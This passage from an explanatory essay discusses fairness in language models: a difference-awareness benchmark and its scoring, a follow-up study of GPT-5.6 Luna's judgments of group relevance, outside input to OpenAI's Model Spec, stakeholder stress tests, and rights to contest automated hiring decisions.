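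Principles about personal characteristics have a similar difficulty. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) show that the principle "Treat everyone the same, whatever their race, sex or religion" can produce wrong answers. An American clothing store that bans headwear can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognize such cases difference awareness. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were based on treating all groups alike.

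Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for treating two groups differently and 1,000 call for treating them the same. Let $A$ be the number of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the correct group. Let $W$ be the number of questions calling for equal treatment on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

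$$
\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}.
$$

A model that gets 600 of the first thousand right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. A model that singles out a group every time, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

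Four of the sets contain factual questions, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010, or whether Black or white workers were overrepresented in an occupation. The other four contain value-based questions, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, whether someone should make an effort to recruit more Black management analysts, or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues left out a third type of test, common in earlier work, that compares how a model completes sentences such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Such prompts don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

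Researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored nearly perfectly on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. The researchers also tried four published prompts for reducing bias, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered difference awareness on nearly every set. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to single out groups where they shouldn't.

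Better information can correct a model's error about an occupation's workforce, but an answer marked wrong on recruiting Black analysts may only conflict with the views of the people who wrote the benchmark, and many American conservatives would disagree with them too. Wang and colleagues accept this. They state the values behind each set, let users choose the sets they agree with, and advise against averaging the scores. Even the factual answers can go out of date, since the legal questions reflect American law at the end of 2024.

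Women leave work to care for children more often than men do, and a model that gave a different answer in order to seem fair would be wrong. But this fact doesn't settle whether a hiring model should give a woman's employment gap less weight than a man's, because that is a question about values.

### Who decides whether group membership matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They gave ten models two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberties and one about helping the least advantaged. Each model had to decide whether group membership was relevant to the question before answering it. They tested each model on the four value-based sets, and in 28 of the 40 combinations this method produced the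 highest difference awareness of the five they compared.

Much of the gain came from models deciding that groups matter almost everywhere. On the questions about recruitment, GPT-5.6 Luna judged group membership relevant 96.7% of the time, although the benchmark's answer was "relevant" for only half. Its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. The table shows how often it agreed with the benchmark, with the figures for equal treatment worked out from the overall accuracy:

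| How GPT-5.6 Luna answered | Questions calling for different treatment | Questions calling for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 77% | 44% |
| After deciding whether groups matter | 90% | 14% |
| After the researchers had told it whether groups matter | 92% | 80% |

The model could mostly apply the distinction to recruitment once someone else had made it. When the researchers gave it the opposite of the benchmark's judgment, accuracy fell to 27%. On the two sets about harmful assumptions and phrases, correct and reversed judgments made much less difference. The experiment suggests that for some questions a developer has to tell the model which cases a general principle covers, and that whoever does this makes most of the decision.

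### Letting outsiders write some of the rules

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025 partly in response to outside comments, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Guo and Wolfe describe the Spec as "a living document" that changes as the company collects feedback. People who comment can point out cases OpenAI missed, but the company decides which comments to adopt.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, considers that inadequate for companies whose rules affect what so many people can say and find out. Abiri calls power legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful, and argues that even a perfectly well-behaved model could lack legitimacy. One of Abiri's examples is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why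 Meta should have the power to make them. Abiri wants institutions the public already recognizes to help write the rules, companies to publish their reasons in a form people can understand, and everyone affected to have access to impartial review.

Public acceptance would not make a rule correct. Most people might approve of a penalty for employment gaps because they have never had a gap themselves. Asking the public about individual cues is also harder than asking about broad aims, because few people have first-hand knowledge of the decisions, as one of the bail surveys showed.

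*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for people to share the decision about what counts as fair without first agreeing on a rule. Anyone with an interest in a model, including its developers, activists, journalists and individual users, can create a "stress test" by collecting examples and choosing a passing score. A model is fair only with respect to a particular collection of tests, and only if it passes all of them. Every claim of fairness should therefore prompt the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" A test can be a single example if one mistake would be bad enough, such as labeling a photograph of a person as something nonhuman.

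Whoever writes a test may keep it secret so that developers cannot train the model to pass it. The developer would digitally sign the model's predictions so that the developer could not later deny them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to pass by using a shortcut when the tests are more numerous and varied. This is plausible for cues that work in some tests and fail in others, but a cue that works in all of them, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, would go unnoticed.

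Collecting the tests takes a lot of work, but Lopez-Paz and colleagues think fair services are important enough to justify it. Some groups would have more work to do than others. An employer already has records of how its staff performed, while a parents' organization would have to track down 200 people, get their applications and find out how they did at work. It could not just add or delete a gap in one résumé, because the proposal allows only real examples, to prevent people from fabricating failures. Outsiders may also have no way to run the model. Lopez-Paz and colleagues give the example of a bank's lending system and suggest that legislation could help.

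Tests by people with different interests will sometimes contradict each other, as the parents' and managers' tests did. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect this and deliberately offer no formula for combining the results into one score. If a model fails a test, the parties are supposed to discuss whether to improve it, limit its use or abandon it. This makes the conflict visible, which is an advantage over a list written by a single employee. But if the parties can't agree, the company still decides, unless a regulator or contract gives somebody else a vote.

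The parties also know different things. Parents know why people leave work and what they do in the meantime, managers know what the job requires, and a statistician can tell whether 200 applications are a fair sample. It would make more sense to ask each group about what it knows, and reserve the wider vote for questions of value, than to give everyone an equal vote on every question. Leaving everything to the statistician would be even worse, because statistical training doesn't teach anyone how many good applicants a company may reject to avoid one bad one. Even with the questions divided this way, people who want a particular answer may try to present their values as expertise.

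### Correcting the rule one case at a time

A right to contest decisions needs less agreement in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish it from recourse, in which an applicant accepts a decision and learns what to change to get a better one. Recourse does little to help someone with an employment gap, since she cannot change the past. To contest the decision, she would argue that it is wrong by the company's own standard, which is presumably to hire people who will do the job well. She could provide a reference showing that her work was good until she left to look after her child.

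This costs much less than a panel of stakeholders and draws on information that the company probably doesn't have. Freiesleben and colleagues base the right on the decision maker's own principles because they expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a company has little reason to give way to principles it does not share.

This kind of appeal cannot change the principles. Abiri wants reviews to be able to change the rules as well as individual outcomes, and appeals could supply evidence for such changes. If most applicants who explain an employment gap win their appeals, the company has good reason to stop counting gaps against people, and it can use their applications to stress-test the next model. That test would still overrepresent people with the time and confidence to appeal. Someone who was out of work because of depression might rather lose the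 job than explain the gap.
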